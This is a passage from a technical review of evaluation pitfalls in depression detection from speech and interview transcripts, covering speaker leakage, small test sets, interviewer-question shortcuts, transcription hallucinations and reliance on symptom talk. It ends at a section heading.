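If a two-class detector makes any errors, its macro-F1 equals its accuracy only when a = d, where a and d are the numbers of correct labels in each class. For a given total of correct labels, any imbalance between a and d lowers macro-F1 and leaves accuracy unchanged.

One of the impossible results probably explains the others. A fine-tuned XLS-R model with adversarial training had an accuracy of 54.76% and a "macro-F1" of 0.7077, regardless of its training set. If a model always predicts the larger class, its accuracy is that class's share of the clips, s, and by the earlier formula its F1 for that class is 2s / (1 + s). For s = 0.5476, this is 0.7077. So the model gave every clip the same label, and the reported macro-F1 is the F1 of a single class.

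The larger class therefore has 391 of the 714 test clips, so giving every clip that label would be right 54.8% of the time. Without overlap, the fine-tuned model that had reached 97.65% beat this baseline by only four points, and the same model with fixed encoder weights did slightly worse than the baseline.

However, the larger class makes up 55% of the test speakers' clips but 69% of all 6,545 clips, so the models were tested on a different balance of classes from the one they trained on. That may have lowered the scores on unfamiliar speakers. Yeh and colleagues also drew the 38 speakers only once, and a model tends to get clips from the same person right or wrong together. The difference between 58.74% and 70.31% may therefore not mean much, but a drop of 39 points is too large to dismiss for the same reason.

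### Why the speaker is easier to learn than the illness

The last column of the table shows how often the models' vectors identified the right speaker among the 38, where chance is 2.6%. The wav2vec 2.0 models identified more than 90% of the speakers, and the overlap raised their accuracy by 12 to 39 points. The XLS-R models identified fewer than 10% and gained only 5 to 8 points. We would expect this pattern if the models were matching voices. But information about identity is not enough, because the wav2vec 2.0 models with fixed weights identified 96% of the speakers and still labelled only 76% or 77% of the clips correctly. Fine-tuning presumably made it easier to tie each voice to a label.

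*Word-Aligned Prosody Reflects Speaker Differences More Than Depression or PTSD Severity* (Yeh, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of information directly. The researchers measured pitch, pitch range, loudness and word duration for each of the 189 DAIC-WOZ participants, and summarised each measurement over many words. Summaries from one half of an interview correlated at 0.84 to 0.996 with those from the other half, but the correlation with PHQ-8 scores was no stronger than 0.044. So a few seconds of speech may reveal a lot about who is talking and almost nothing about how depressed that person is. The study covers only four measurements, and an encoder's vectors contain many others, some of which may track depression better.

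The models may be recognising the recording session rather than the voice. DAIC-WOZ has one interview per person, so the microphone, the background noise and the person's distance from the microphone also identify the participant. To separate voice from session, researchers need several recordings of each person. *Manifestation of depression in speech overlaps with characteristics used to represent* describes such a collection, which recorded 65 people on different dates as the severity of their depression changed. A model that only recognised the speaker would make the same prediction for that person on every date.

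Training and testing on the same person can be legitimate when the task is to monitor a patient whom the clinic already knows. Yeh, Sun and colleagues say their overlapping condition simulates such "repeated diagnosis". But each person's training and test clips come from one interview and share one label, whereas a returning patient may have recovered. A model that repeated the old label would then be wrong just when a new assessment mattered. A fair test for this use would train on a patient's earlier recordings and test on later ones. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies* also rejects random splits here, because they let a model use a patient's future condition to predict the past.

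### Leakage in other corpora

*Layer-wise Cross-Lingual Depression Detection from Speech* reports a similar comparison on MODMA and E-DAIC, using WavLM with fixed weights followed by logistic regression. When no speaker appeared in both the training and test sets, F1 for the depressed class was 0.628 on MODMA and 0.481 on E-DAIC. When clips from the same speaker could appear in both sets, F1 rose to 0.856 and 0.747, and AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.933 on MODMA and from 0.643 to 0.888 on E-DAIC. Scaling the features using pooled training and test data, another common fault, changed the scores by less than 0.001.

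The clips in this experiment were three seconds long, and each overlapped the next by half. A random split can therefore put the same 1.5 seconds of sound in both the training and test data, so some of the increase may come from duplicated audio rather than from recognising speakers. The size of the increase is also uncertain. The leakage comparison gives leak-free F1 scores of 0.628 on Mandarin and 0.481 on English, but elsewhere the paper reports leak-free scores of 0.463 and 0.638 for the same encoder layer and classifier. With so few test speakers, a different split can easily change the score this much. Still, the scores with leakage are higher than both sets of leak-free scores.

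The paper also traces a published F1 of about 0.95 on CMDC to a leaky split. The score comes from Chen's 2025 thesis on English and Mandarin speech, and the public code shows that the split did not group clips by speaker. Xia's text detector has nearly the same F1 on CMDC with a participant-disjoint split, so the score alone doesn't show whether the test was sound.

In the exchange over Saeb and colleagues' paper, Little and colleagues objected that keeping speakers apart makes scores too low. With few participants, setting some aside leaves the model with less variety to learn from, and it may underfit, failing to learn even real patterns. *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (2017) accepts that underfitting can happen but finds that it could not, by itself, explain the gap in voice and finger-tapping data from mPower, a smartphone study of Parkinson's disease. In the DAIC-WOZ experiment,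 the training set with overlap included more speakers, up to 189 compared with 151, but the same number of clips. The extra variety is unlikely to account for a 39-point difference.

*Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* also proposes permutation tests that detect the problem. These shuffle the labels among participants, so that each person gets a random label but all of that person's records still share it. The labels then have no systematic connection with disease, so a model that still predicts them well on a random split of the records must be recognising people. Anyone with the data and code behind a suspicious score can run this check.

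### How common the fault is

Danylenko and Unold (2025), in *Common Pitfalls and Recommendations for Use of Machine Learning*, assessed 66 studies that predict PHQ-8 scores from DAIC-WOZ. They found leakage in six and could not rule it out in another 16, because the papers did not describe well enough how the data were prepared and split. The share with leakage is therefore between 9% and 33%, if the other 44 descriptions are accurate. The review covers predictions of severity, so the rate may differ for yes-or-no detectors such as Huang and colleagues'.

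Danylenko and Unold also ran their own experiment, which shows that leakage can make a model worse as well as make it look better. They reserved 20% of the participants for a final test and ran cross-validation twice on the rest, once with folds made of whole participants and once with folds made of single utterances. They measured the average error in PHQ-8 points.

| Audio model | Error in cross-validation | Error on the reserved participants |
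|---|---|---|
| Folds of whole participants | 4.98 | 5.00 |
| Folds of single utterances (leakage) | 3.60 | 5.37 |

Predicting the average training score for every reserved participant gives an error of 5.15. The model with leakage did worse than this, although its cross-validation error suggested a clear success. The likely reason is that Danylenko and Unold trained until the error on the validation fold stopped falling. If that fold contains speakers from the training data, memorising their voices keeps lowering the error, so training continues after it has stopped helping with new people.

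Leakage had less effect on their text model. The cross-validation error fell from 4.76 to 4.51, a difference that was not statistically significant, and the error on the reserved participants did not change. The words in a 10- to 30-second utterance probably identify a speaker less well than the sound does. A leaky split therefore casts more doubt on an audio score than on a text score, at least on this corpus.

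### Picking a winner on 56 people

A score on a small test set can be high or low by chance, even when no speaker appears in both the training and test data. *Systematic Misestimation of Machine Learning Performance in Neuroimaging Studies of Depression* (2019) tested a single trained classifier of brain scans on many samples of 50 people. Its accuracy averaged 0.66 but ranged from 0.48 to 0.88. The same applies to speech. E-DAIC's official test set has 56 participants, so the measured accuracy of a detector with a true accuracy of 0.75 has a standard error of 0.058, and scores between about 0.64 and 0.86 would be unremarkable.

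If researchers try many detectors and report the best, they select for good luck as well as for quality. Suppose that 96 detectors all have a true accuracy of 0.75 and make their errors independently. By the binomial distribution, the best of them will score about 0.88 on average on 56 people. Real detectors tested on the same people tend to make similar errors, so the actual inflation is smaller, but reporting the best score never biases the result downward.

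Ishikawa and Duke tested how far rankings on the official E-DAIC test set can be trusted. They built 96 detectors from eight combinations of inputs (audio, video, text and a language model's score), two ways of pooling a participant's data, and six learning algorithms. They ranked the detectors by five-fold cross-validation on the 219 participants outside the test set, and again by their scores on the 56 test participants. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.70. The detector that ranked first in cross-validation came 20th on the test set, and the one that ranked first on the test set came 41st in cross-validation. No detector made the top three in both rankings.

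They then drew 4,000 new samples of 56 from the test participants, with replacement, and reranked the detectors on each. The original test winner came first in only 32.3% of these samples, and its 95% range ran from 1st to 19th place. A lead of a few points on this test set is therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another. The two rankings disagree partly by chance and partly because only the official test set consists entirely of operator-free interviews.

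Published results also suggest that many high scores in small studies are partly luck. *A Tutorial on Clinical Speech AI Development* (2024) reports that, among 59 speech classifiers for Alzheimer's disease, reported accuracy tended to be lower on larger datasets, although more data should not make a properly trained model worse. *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science* (2024) points to overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training data, and to publication bias, in which high scores are more likely to be published. Both have more effect in small samples. Larger studies may also include more varied patients, which would make their task harder, so the trend does not show how much of any one score is luck.

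### A more sober figure, and how much data a test needs

Ishikawa and Duke's cross-validation on E-DAIC, which holds out each of the 275 participants in turn, is a better reference point than the official test set. Their detector that combined the transcripts with a language model's estimate had a macro-F1 of 0.723, which they believe is the highest reported under this protocol. The transcripts alone gave 0.621, and adding audio or video did not consistently help.

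The result is steadier because the test uses almost five times as many people as the official one. The detector's accuracy of 0.76 has a 95% interval of about five points either way. Researchers can still try many designs under this protocol and publish the best, so 0.723 may be slightly high. A paper that reports 0.90 on E-DAIC needs to explain what its model does that this one could not, and its data split is the natural first thing to check.

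Even 275 people may be too few. In *Toward Corpus Size Requirements for Training and Evaluating Depression Risk Models* (2025), Rutowski, Harati and colleagues used recordings from their employer, Ellipsis Health. People using the company's app answer questions aloud about topics such as their home life, then fill in the PHQ-8. The recordings include more than 65,000 spoken answers, averaging about 80 seconds each. The researchers trained text and audio models on 200 to 51,000 answers and tested them on 200 to 7,000, with no speaker in both sets. They repeated every combination of sizes 25 times with different random samples to see how much the AUROC varied.

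Results were noisy with fewer than about 1,000 test answers, and the models needed at least 2,000 training answers to be stable. The table shows how many test answers it took to keep the AUROC within a narrow or a wide band around its average. For an average of 0.70, the narrow band runs from about 0.68 to 0.72 and the wide band from 0.63 to 0.77.

| Training answers | Text, narrow band | Audio, narrow band | Text, wide band | Audio, wide band |
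|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | More than 7,000 | More than 7,000 | More than 7,000 | 2,000 |
| 500 | More than 7,000 | More than 7,000 | 500 | 500 |
| 2,000 | 7,000 | More than 7,000 | 500 | 500 |
| 20,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 200 | 500 |
| About 50,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 200 | 200 |

With 500 or fewer training answers, even 7,000 test answers were not enough for the narrow band, because the models changed too much from one training sample to the next. A bigger test set alone would therefore not make results on today's public corpora stable. In separate experiments, Rutowski and colleagues found that the smaller class needs at least 200 cases. E-DAIC has 86 depressed participants by PHQ-8 score, and the DAIC-WOZ test set has only 14.

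These thresholds are only approximate for other corpora. They count answers rather than people, and an 80-second answer contains less information than a whole interview. But 1,000 answers drawn at random from this test collection would come from roughly 750 different people, so 1,000 clips cut from 50 interviews are not equivalent. The company cannot share the recordings, so outside researchers cannot repeat the analysis. Rutowski and colleagues also consider their own estimates of variation too low, because they tuned every model on a fixed set of about 7,000 further answers, and small studies do not have such a set.

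### Near-ceiling scores with a sound split

Leakage cannot explain why Xia's CMDC detector and Daly and Olukoya's ANDROIDS detector failed on other corpora, because both near-ceiling scores came from splits in which no participant appeared in both the training and test sets.

Small samples and selection do not seem to explain the high scores either. Xia reported an accuracy of about 0.98 on 78 people. If the detector's true accuracy within CMDC were only 0.80, the standard error would be 0.045, and 0.98 would be about four standard errors too high. The best of 96 independent attempts is typically only about two and a half standard errors above the true value. At the same true accuracy, the ANDROIDS detector's score of 0.958 on 116 people would also be about four standard errors too high. Trying many settings may have added a few points to both scores, but the detectors almost certainly do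 separate depressed from non-depressed participants within their own corpora. They must therefore rely on something that the depressed participants in a corpus have in common, not something that identifies them individually.

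## Test whether the interviewer's questions give the answer away

Interviewers may ask the depressed participants in a corpus similar questions. In a semi-structured interview, the interviewer covers a set list of topics but chooses follow-up questions based on the participant's answers. The interviewer's side of the transcript therefore contains some information about those answers, and a detector that reads it may get the label right without learning anything about how depressed people talk.

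### How a follow-up reveals the answer

Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, reproduce part of an interview in which the interviewer, Ellie, asks whether the participant has ever been diagnosed with depression. She may ask anyone this, so the question reveals little by itself. But she then asks "how long ago were you diagnosed", "do you still go to therapy now" and "why did you stop", which make sense only after a yes, so a detector can infer the answer from these follow-ups alone. In this interview, the detector Burdisso and colleagues trained on Ellie's words used only four of her questions, and her initial question about a diagnosis was not among them.

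The participant was diagnosed at about the age of ten and had not gone to therapy since their teens, whereas the PHQ-8 covers the previous two weeks. So the follow-ups indicate a psychiatric history, which makes present depression more likely but isn't a sign of it. A detector that relies on these follow-ups would lack that cue on a corpus whose interviewer never asks about therapy. In a psychiatric clinic, where nearly everyone has had treatment, it might flag nearly everyone.

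### One model for each speaker

The check is to train the same kind of model twice on the same split, once with only the interviewer's words and once with only the participant's. If the interviewer-only model does clearly better than a program that gives everyone the same label, the questions give away at least part of the answer, even if the participant-only model does better still.

Burdisso and colleagues, who believe they were the first to report this problem in DAIC-WOZ, ran the check with a Longformer and a graph convolutional network (GCN). The Longformer is a language model for long texts that takes word order into account. The GCN ignores word order and links each interview to the words in it, and links words that tend to occur together. They trained both models on 107 interviews and scored them on the 35 in the development set, because the test labels were not public. The models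 had little to learn from in Ellie's speech. She spoke about 190 words per training interview, from a vocabulary of 232, while the participants used 5,858 different words.

| Words given to the model | Longformer, macro-F1 | Longformer, errors | GCN, macro-F1 | GCN, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant only | 0.72 | 9 | 0.85 | 5 |
| Interviewer only | 0.84 | 5 | 0.88 | 4 |
| Both models must say "depressed" | 0.79 | 6 | 0.90 | 3 |

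The paper doesn't give the error counts, but with 12 depressed and 23 non-depressed participants, only one set of counts fits the F1 scores of the two classes. A model that flagged nobody would make 12 errors and have a macro-F1 of 0.40. All four single models do much better, so Ellie's questions carry information about the label.

The comparison between speakers also depends on very few people. The GCN classified only one more person out of 35 correctly when it read Ellie instead of the participant. Burdisso and colleagues deliberately exploited the bias to get a combined score of 0.90, then the highest for text alone on this corpus, but this improved on the interviewer-only result by just one more person. They also tried 100 settings for each model and kept the best, apparently judging by the same 35 people, so all of these scores are probably too high.

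The Longformer has a wider gap, nine errors against five, but the comparison may have put the participant-only model at a disadvantage. Judging by its name, longformer-mini-1024, the model processes at most 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). Ellie's side averaged 567 tokens in the training data and the participants' side 1,606, so the participant-only model probably didn't process the end of many interviews. This doesn't seem to have lowered its score much. When Burdisso and colleagues trained it on only the second half of each interview, which would usually fit, its macro-F1 was 0.73, almost the same as before.

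### Where the evidence sits in the interview

Cutting the interviews in half had a much larger effect on the interviewer-only Longformer. It scored 0.84 on the second half, as high as on the whole interview, and only 0.60 on the first. Ellie tends to ask about past mental health problems in the second half.

The GCN gives every word a probability of belonging to the depressed class, and Burdisso and colleagues called a word a keyword if this probability was above 0.5. They drew heatmaps in which each column is an interview, running from start to end, and the colour shows how densely the keywords occur. In the interviewer-only maps, almost every depressed participant's column has a coloured patch, usually a single one somewhat past the middle, while most of the control group's columns have none. In the participant-only maps, keywords are scattered over the whole interview with no clear pattern.

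The heatmaps show that the interviewer-only GCN relies on a few questions, but they are weaker evidence that the participant-only GCN has learned real signs of depression. Someone who answers "no i haven't gone to therapy since i was a teenager" reveals the same history as the question, so the effect of asking remains even after the interviewer's words are deleted. Evidence spread over a whole interview can also come from a shortcut present throughout, such as the topics one group talks about.

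### Three corpora, and a test on unseen people

Watawana and colleagues repeated the comparison on DAIC-WOZ, E-DAIC and ANDROIDS, again with a Longformer and a GCN. Each cell below is a macro-F1.

| Participants scored | Longformer, participant only | Longformer, interviewer only | GCN, participant only | GCN, interviewer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANDROIDS, five folds | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
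| DAIC-WOZ, development set | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| DAIC-WOZ, test set | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| E-DAIC, development set | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

Their conclusion that the bias holds across corpora and architectures is too strong for DAIC-WOZ and E-DAIC. They tried several configurations of each model and kept the one that did best on the development set. Both versions of the GCN scored 26 points lower on the DAIC-WOZ test set than on the development set. The participant-only GCN still trailed by three points overall, but it was ahead on the depressed class, with an F1 of 0.56 against 0.54. On the E-DAIC test set, it led on that class by 0.47 to 0.33.

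The Longformer showed the opposite pattern on DAIC-WOZ, where the participant-only model did better than the interviewer-only one. The class F1 scores imply that the participant-only model found seven of the 14 depressed people in the 47-person test set, and the interviewer-only model found three. Watawana and colleagues suggest that a model which takes meaning into account may be less prone to the shortcut. But on E-DAIC's test set, the participant-only Longformer scored 0.40 and the interviewer-only one scored 0.56. The interviewer-only Longformer's score on the development set also varied between studies, from 0.84 in the 2024 study to 0.73 in this one. Noise from small samples explains these reversals at least as well as a difference between architectures does.

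Ellie's questions therefore contain some information about the label, but for unseen participants it is modest and may be no more than their own words contain. A detector trained on both speakers could still rely on the pattern in Ellie's follow-up questions if that is the easiest one to learn, and because the pattern depends on her script, it may not hold in another corpus. Neither research group tested its interviewer-only models on a different corpus, so we don't know how much of the drop between corpora comes from this shortcut.

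### ANDROIDS and the text in the gaps

The ANDROIDS result is far too large to be noise. An interviewer-only macro-F1 of 0.98 corresponds to about two errors in 116 people, while the participant-only Longformer made about 24. But the follow-up mechanism should hardly work on this corpus, because Tao and colleagues instructed the interviewer to speak as little as possible, and Altalhi, Guha and Vinciarelli (2026) say in *Depression Markers in Speech* that all speakers were asked the same questions in the same order. If that were strictly true and the transcripts were perfect, the interviewer's text would be identical in every interview and no model could learn anything from it.

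Watawana and colleagues found the GCN's keywords in questions about the person's family, the past week and work. The interviewers may have worded these questions differently for patients and controls, or added remarks. Tao and colleagues recruited the controls by word of mouth, so an interviewer might have spoken to some of them less formally, which in Italian changes pronouns and verb endings. These are guesses, but anyone who listens to the recordings could check them.

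The transcripts are another possible source. To make them, Watawana and colleagues took the times of the participants' turns, treated everything in between as the interviewer, and ran speech recognition on those gaps. Each gap contains the question, but also silence, background noise and any other sounds before the participant spoke. They used Whisper large-v3, an OpenAI speech recognition model that tends to produce text where nobody is speaking. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an experiment in which it did so for 40.3% of recordings without speech, often producing phrases typical of subtitles. The rate varied with the length of the recording. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) reports that adding other sounds before or after speech also induces many such phrases, and most gaps probably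 contain speech with other sounds before or after it.

*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 61.9% on pure silence and describes the invented phrases as a small set that can be listed. A classifier can easily pick up words that recur in this way. One of the E-DAIC excerpts that Watawana and colleagues print has the interviewer saying "Thanks for watching!" in the middle of a conversation about emotions. WhisperX, the software they used, can check for speech before transcribing, which should remove some of these phrases, but this one evidently got through.

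Invented phrases would reveal the label only if the gaps differed between the groups, and they do. The following figures are the average length of the whole interview minus the participants' average speaking time, both as reported by Tao and colleagues.

| ANDROIDS interviews, average seconds | Depressed | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Whole interview | 198.8 | 268.0 |
| Participant's turns | 176.4 | 207.9 |
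| Everything else | 22.4 | 60.1 |

Controls' interviews have almost three times as much time outside the participant's turns, so a control's "interviewer" text comes from much more audio and may contain more words, whether spoken or invented in transcription. Nobody has shown that this explains the score of 0.98. A researcher could test this by transcribing the gaps by hand and retraining the interviewer-only model, and by training a classifier only on the total length of the gaps. Watawana and colleagues acknowledge that transcription errors and the way speech was assigned to speakers may have affected their comparison, and they recommend verified transcripts of both speakers.

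### Length and timing

A model doesn't need the interviewer's words to learn from the way an interview went. The length of the ANDROIDS interviews already separates the groups fairly well. If lengths follow a normal distribution in each group, with averages m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, then the AUROC of the rule "the shorter the interview, the more likely depression" is

AUROC = Φ((m₂ − m₁) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

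where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With the averages in the table and standard deviations of 99.2 and 45.3 seconds, this gives 0.74. That is only an approximation, since real lengths are unlikely to be exactly normal, but it comes from a rule that uses no speech at all. Removing the interviewer weakens the cue without eliminating it. For the participants' turns alone, the same formula gives 0.61.

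More than half of the 69-second difference between the groups lies outside the participants' turns. Depressed people tend to take longer to answer, which should make the gaps in their interviews longer, but in ANDROIDS the patients' gaps are shorter. The shorter gaps therefore probably come from how the interviews were run or recorded, and a detector that relied on them would be learning the project's procedures rather than signs of depression.

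Timing also helps predict the label in DAIC-WOZ. Kang, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?*, reduced each interview to 24 numbers about its turns, such as their average duration, the share of silence in them and the delay before the participant answers. They took the whole set of measurements from research on lie detection rather than tailoring it to this corpus. A logistic regression on these numbers had a macro-F1 of 0.746 on 33 development participants and 0.631 on 45 test participants. On the test set, a large language encoder given the participants' words also scored 0.631, and an encoder given their voices scored 0.545. The timing model's confidence interval is wide, though, running from 0.47 to 0.77.

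Slow answers and long pauses can be real signs of depression, but nine of the 24 numbers describe only Ellie's turns, and five more compare her turns with the participant's. Ellie has a fixed set of prompts, so the length of her turn may be enough to tell some of them apart. If so, the timing could reveal the follow-up about therapy even with every word removed. Kang and colleagues raise this concern and propose rerunning the analysis with only the participant's timing, or comparing only turns that follow the same prompt.

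The same concern applies to detectors that appear to use only participants' words. Ishikawa and Duke's text model on E-DAIC adds four measurements to each turn's text, including the time since the previous turn. That interval normally contains Ellie's question. An audio detector that processes the whole recording receives both the timing and her voice. Neither Burdisso and colleagues nor Watawana and colleagues tested audio, so the size of the interviewer effect in audio detectors is an open question.

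### Questions as context

According to Burdisso and colleagues, several papers include Ellie's prompts in a model's input on the grounds that this context helps the model pick out what matters in the answers. This is reasonable, since some answers mean little without the question. In two of the E-DAIC excerpts, Ellie asks whether the participant still goes to therapy, and one participant replies "yes" and the other "no absolutely not". Ishikawa and Duke make a similar case for giving the questions to language models that have not been trained on the corpus's labels, since these models never learn which questions go with which label.

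A higher score after adding the interviewer's questions doesn't settle the matter, because the score would rise whether the questions provide useful context or give the answer away. If they provide context, the model that reads both speakers should at least beat the interviewer-only model by a clear margin. In the 2024 study, requiring the two single-speaker models to agree improved the GCN slightly but made the Longformer worse than its interviewer-only version. This is not a full test of the context argument, since neither combined model received a question together with its answer.

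A more direct test, which requires no retraining, is to keep the questions that a depressed participant was asked and replace the answers with those that non-depressed participants gave to the same questions. The model's prediction should change if it uses the questions as context for the answers, but stay the same if it has learned the shortcut. Some follow-up questions may have too few non-depressed respondents for this to work, which would itself be a warning that those questions give the diagnosis away.

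Another option is to train and test the model only on questions that every participant was asked. The interviewer's text is then the same for everyone, so it cannot give away the label, but the model can still use it to work out what "yes" refers to. If adding the questions still improves performance, the improvement comes from context. Neither group of researchers ran these two tests.

### The two near-ceiling detectors

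Xia's CMDC detector is an obvious detector to test because it reads each question together with its answer. But if every participant was asked CMDC's 12 standard questions in the same words, the questions cannot separate the depressed participants from the others. A model given only the interviewer's words would then give every participant the same score, which is quick to confirm. On another corpus, different questions could still push everyone's score to the same side of the threshold, as seems to have happened in MODMA and PDCH. Differences in the answers could have the same effect.

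It isn't clear whether the input to Daly and Olukoya's ANDROIDS detector included the interviewer's speech. Ishikawa and Duke write that both branches work on segments of the interview, but don't say whose speech the segments contain. The corpus's download page, *Androids Depression Corpus*, lists 116 recordings of whole interviews in one folder and 874 clips in another, along with the times of the turns. Tao and colleagues identify the clips as the participants' turns. Checking which folder the released code reads from should settle the question.

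If the detector processed whole interviews, the gaps are enough to explain its macro-F1 of 0.955, because they alone were enough for 0.98. But it could have scored nearly as high without them, since Watawana and colleagues' participant-only GCN reached 0.93 on the same corpus. The patients' own words, or the way Whisper transcribed them, therefore also separate the two groups almost completely.

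## Test whether the text model depends on talk of symptoms

Deleting the interviewer's words does not remove talk of symptoms from the participant's answers. A participant who mentions a low mood, broken sleep or a therapist gives information close to what a depression questionnaire collects. A text classifier can score well by detecting these remarks, without learning anything about how depressed people phrase things, but only on interviews that prompt people to make them.

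### How the interview supplies the symptoms

In DAIC, the interview covers many of the same topics as the PHQ-8, the questionnaire that supplies the label. The corpus manual, USC ICT's *E-DAIC Depression Database*, describes the interviews as a way to support the diagnosis of anxiety, depression and post-traumatic stress disorder. The PHQ-8 also asks about mood and sleep, so someone who tells Ellie about sleeping badly has probably just reported it on the form.

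A classifier trained on these transcripts will tend to give symptom words positive weights, because depressed participants use them more. In a corpus whose prompts are about holidays or hobbies, those words are rare. Almost everyone's score then drops, perhaps below the threshold, and symptom words no longer separate depressed participants from the rest.

Published accuracies fit this account fairly well. Fisher and colleagues found that text detectors had a pooled accuracy of 0.84 on structured clinical interviews and 0.75 on answers to open-ended questions. When they tested study characteristics one at a time, only the source of the text significantly predicted accuracy, though it explained just 13.6% of the variation between studies. Their table lists an accuracy of 0.942 for a 2024 study by Gao that asked about recent events, sleep, mood and suicidal tendencies, and 0.67 for a 2022 study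 by Pérez-Toro that asked people with Parkinson's disease about their daily routines.

There are exceptions. Demiroglu's 2020 study reached 0.85 on German interviews with questions such as "What is your favorite dish?" However, its 100 records came from 84 people, so leave-one-out testing may have put some speakers in both the training and test data. Conversations with therapists, which presumably include a lot of talk about symptoms, had the lowest pooled accuracy, 0.70. That figure comes from two studies, but it makes sense if detectors rely on the subject of the conversation, because talk of distress can't distinguish depressed people from others when everyone is in counselling.

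People also bring up symptoms in conversations with no protocol for asking about them. *Depression Detection at the Point of Care* (2026) analyses routine primary care visits, which cover many topics. A model that averages over short chunks of text did well on these visits. The paper's explanation is that the chunks capture brief, localized disclosures of symptoms, which a model processing the whole conversation may dilute.

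### Two kinds of passage from one participant

Ishikawa and Duke measured this dependence by comparing passages from the same E-DAIC interview. They had a language model, gpt-oss-20b, rate each chunk of a participant's speech from 0 (no depression-related topic or cue) to 3 (strong, direct or repeated signs of the speaker's own depression). It also recorded whether the remark was about the speaker, about someone else, generic or a denial. It could use neighbouring text only to clarify details such as whom a remark was about. Ishikawa and Duke fixed these instructions in advance, so they could not adjust the passages after seeing the detectors' scores.

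They used the ratings to assemble a symptom-dense slice and a symptom-light slice for each participant, with at least ten seconds of speech in each, and left out the material in between. For participant i, the quantity of interest is

Δᵢ = pᵢ(dense) − pᵢ(light)

where p is the detector's predicted probability of depression. The mean of Δ was 0.422 for the text model, over 275 participants, and −0.004 for the audio model. A rise of 0.422 would take a person from 0.25, well below the usual threshold, to 0.67 within one interview.

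Among the 132 participants who had pairs for both text and audio, the text model's shift exceeded the audio model's by 0.409 on average. This is slightly less than the difference between the two means above because the text mean includes everyone. Ishikawa and Duke repeated the analysis with five random seeds. The text shift was positive every time, and the confidence interval for audio always included zero. The difference between the two shifts had a standard deviation of 0.046 across seeds.

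They used a sign-flip permutation test to check whether the gap could be due to chance. If text were no more sensitive than audio, each participant's gap would be as likely to be negative as positive, so they flipped the signs at random 5,000 times and counted how often the average gap was at least as large as the real one. The p-value was 0.0002 for every seed, which is 1/5,001, the smallest value that 5,000 flips can normally give.

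The text shift is also too large to have come only from the 86 depressed participants, though Ishikawa and Duke don't report this. No one's probability can rise by more than 1, so a rise among those 86 alone would produce a mean rise of at most 86/275, or 0.313. For the mean rise to reach 0.422, the probability must have risen by at least 0.16 on average among the other 189, and probably by much more, because the depressed participants can't all have gone from 0 to 1. Some rise is reasonable, since people below the cut-off may have mild symptoms. Still, the text model evidently reacts to symptom talk from people whom the corpus labels "not depressed".

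### What the pairing leaves open

Both slices come from one person, so age, accent, microphone and depression label are the same in each. The shift therefore cannot come from differences between the depressed and non-depressed groups, or from the model recognising individuals.

The slices may differ in other ways, though. The dense passages probably come later, when Ellie asks about mental health, and they may also be sadder in general. A stricter comparison would pair each dense passage with one that is equally negative but about something else, such as a quarrel at work.

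The result also depends on the rubric, as Ishikawa and Duke acknowledge. No expert marked the passages by hand, and the paper doesn't say which ratings counted as dense. All 275 participants had enough dense speech to be included, even though most were not depressed. Ellie's questions may draw some symptom talk from everyone, or the threshold may have been low. It also matters how the rubric handled denials, because "I've never been depressed" is about depression but should lower the score.

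A shift near zero could mean that the audio model learned nothing or that it found a lasting sign of depression in the voice. Depression lasts for weeks, so a model that detects such a sign should give a person about the same score in both passages. Telling these explanations apart requires the model's AUROC, which the paper doesn't report. The language model also chose the passages by their words, which makes a large shift more likely for text than for audio.

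A shift in scores also doesn't show how much the text model's accuracy depends on symptom talk, because an equal rise for everyone would leave the ranking unchanged. The model's AUROC on the symptom-light slices alone would show this, but that figure is missing. An AUROC near 0.5 would mean the model needs symptom talk, while one close to its AUROC on whole interviews would mean it has other evidence.

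### Taking the symptom talk out

*DepressionAgent* (2026) reports a test of this kind on D-Vlog, a collection of YouTube video diaries. Its detector prompts a language model in several steps to weigh evidence from the transcript, sound and images, without training on the corpus's labels. The researchers first removed explicit depression-related terms from the transcripts, then removed the whole sentences containing them. The counts below are calculated from the rates they report for the 885 available videos.

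| Transcript | Accuracy | F1 | Missed, of 490 depressed | False alarms, of 395 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.924 | 0.932 | 31 | 36 |
| Without the terms | 0.902 | 0.909 | 54 | 33 |
| Without the sentences | 0.869 | 0.875 | 85 | 31 |

Without the sentences, the detector missed nearly three times as many depressed speakers, but it still found 405 of the 490. It still had the sound and images, but those alone gave an accuracy of only 0.638, so most of its remaining success must come from the other sentences.

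This is evidence against the idea that text detectors rely only on explicit mentions of the illness. It is weaker evidence that they find subtle markers, because deleting the sentences that name depression doesn't change the topic of a video about living with it. If annotators inferred D-Vlog's labels from the text itself, text would predict those labels well for that reason alone. Fisher and colleagues excluded social media text from their review partly because many such datasets are labeled that way.

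Talk of symptoms can lead the detector to make errors. Clinicians who reviewed 30 of the videos found that it had mistaken an educational statement about suicide risk for the speaker's own experience. In another case, it treated a complaint about uncomfortable bedding as a persistent sleep problem.

In *Scalable depression monitoring with smartphone speech using a multimodal benchmark*, Emden, Richter and colleagues (2026) drew a finer distinction between what people talk about and how they phrase it. They collected 3,151 voice diaries in which 284 German speakers answered "How did you feel last week?", and used them to predict scores on the Beck Depression Inventory, a self-report questionnaire. The best single text model explained 34% of the variation in scores, and the best audio model explained 6%.

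They then altered the transcripts and retrained the text model. Performance fell most when they removed the words that carry the topic and kept only function words, such as articles and pronouns. It fell less when they shuffled the words within each sentence or removed the function words. So the topic contributed most, but phrasing also contributed. Diaries in a group that Emden and colleagues labelled "Distress & care", which mentioned psychiatrists and medication, had a mean Beck score of 12.9, compared with 2.0 for diaries about teaching. Only 40 people contributed to the first group and 45 to the second, so these averages may partly reflect who was speaking.

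### Distress interviews and casual talk

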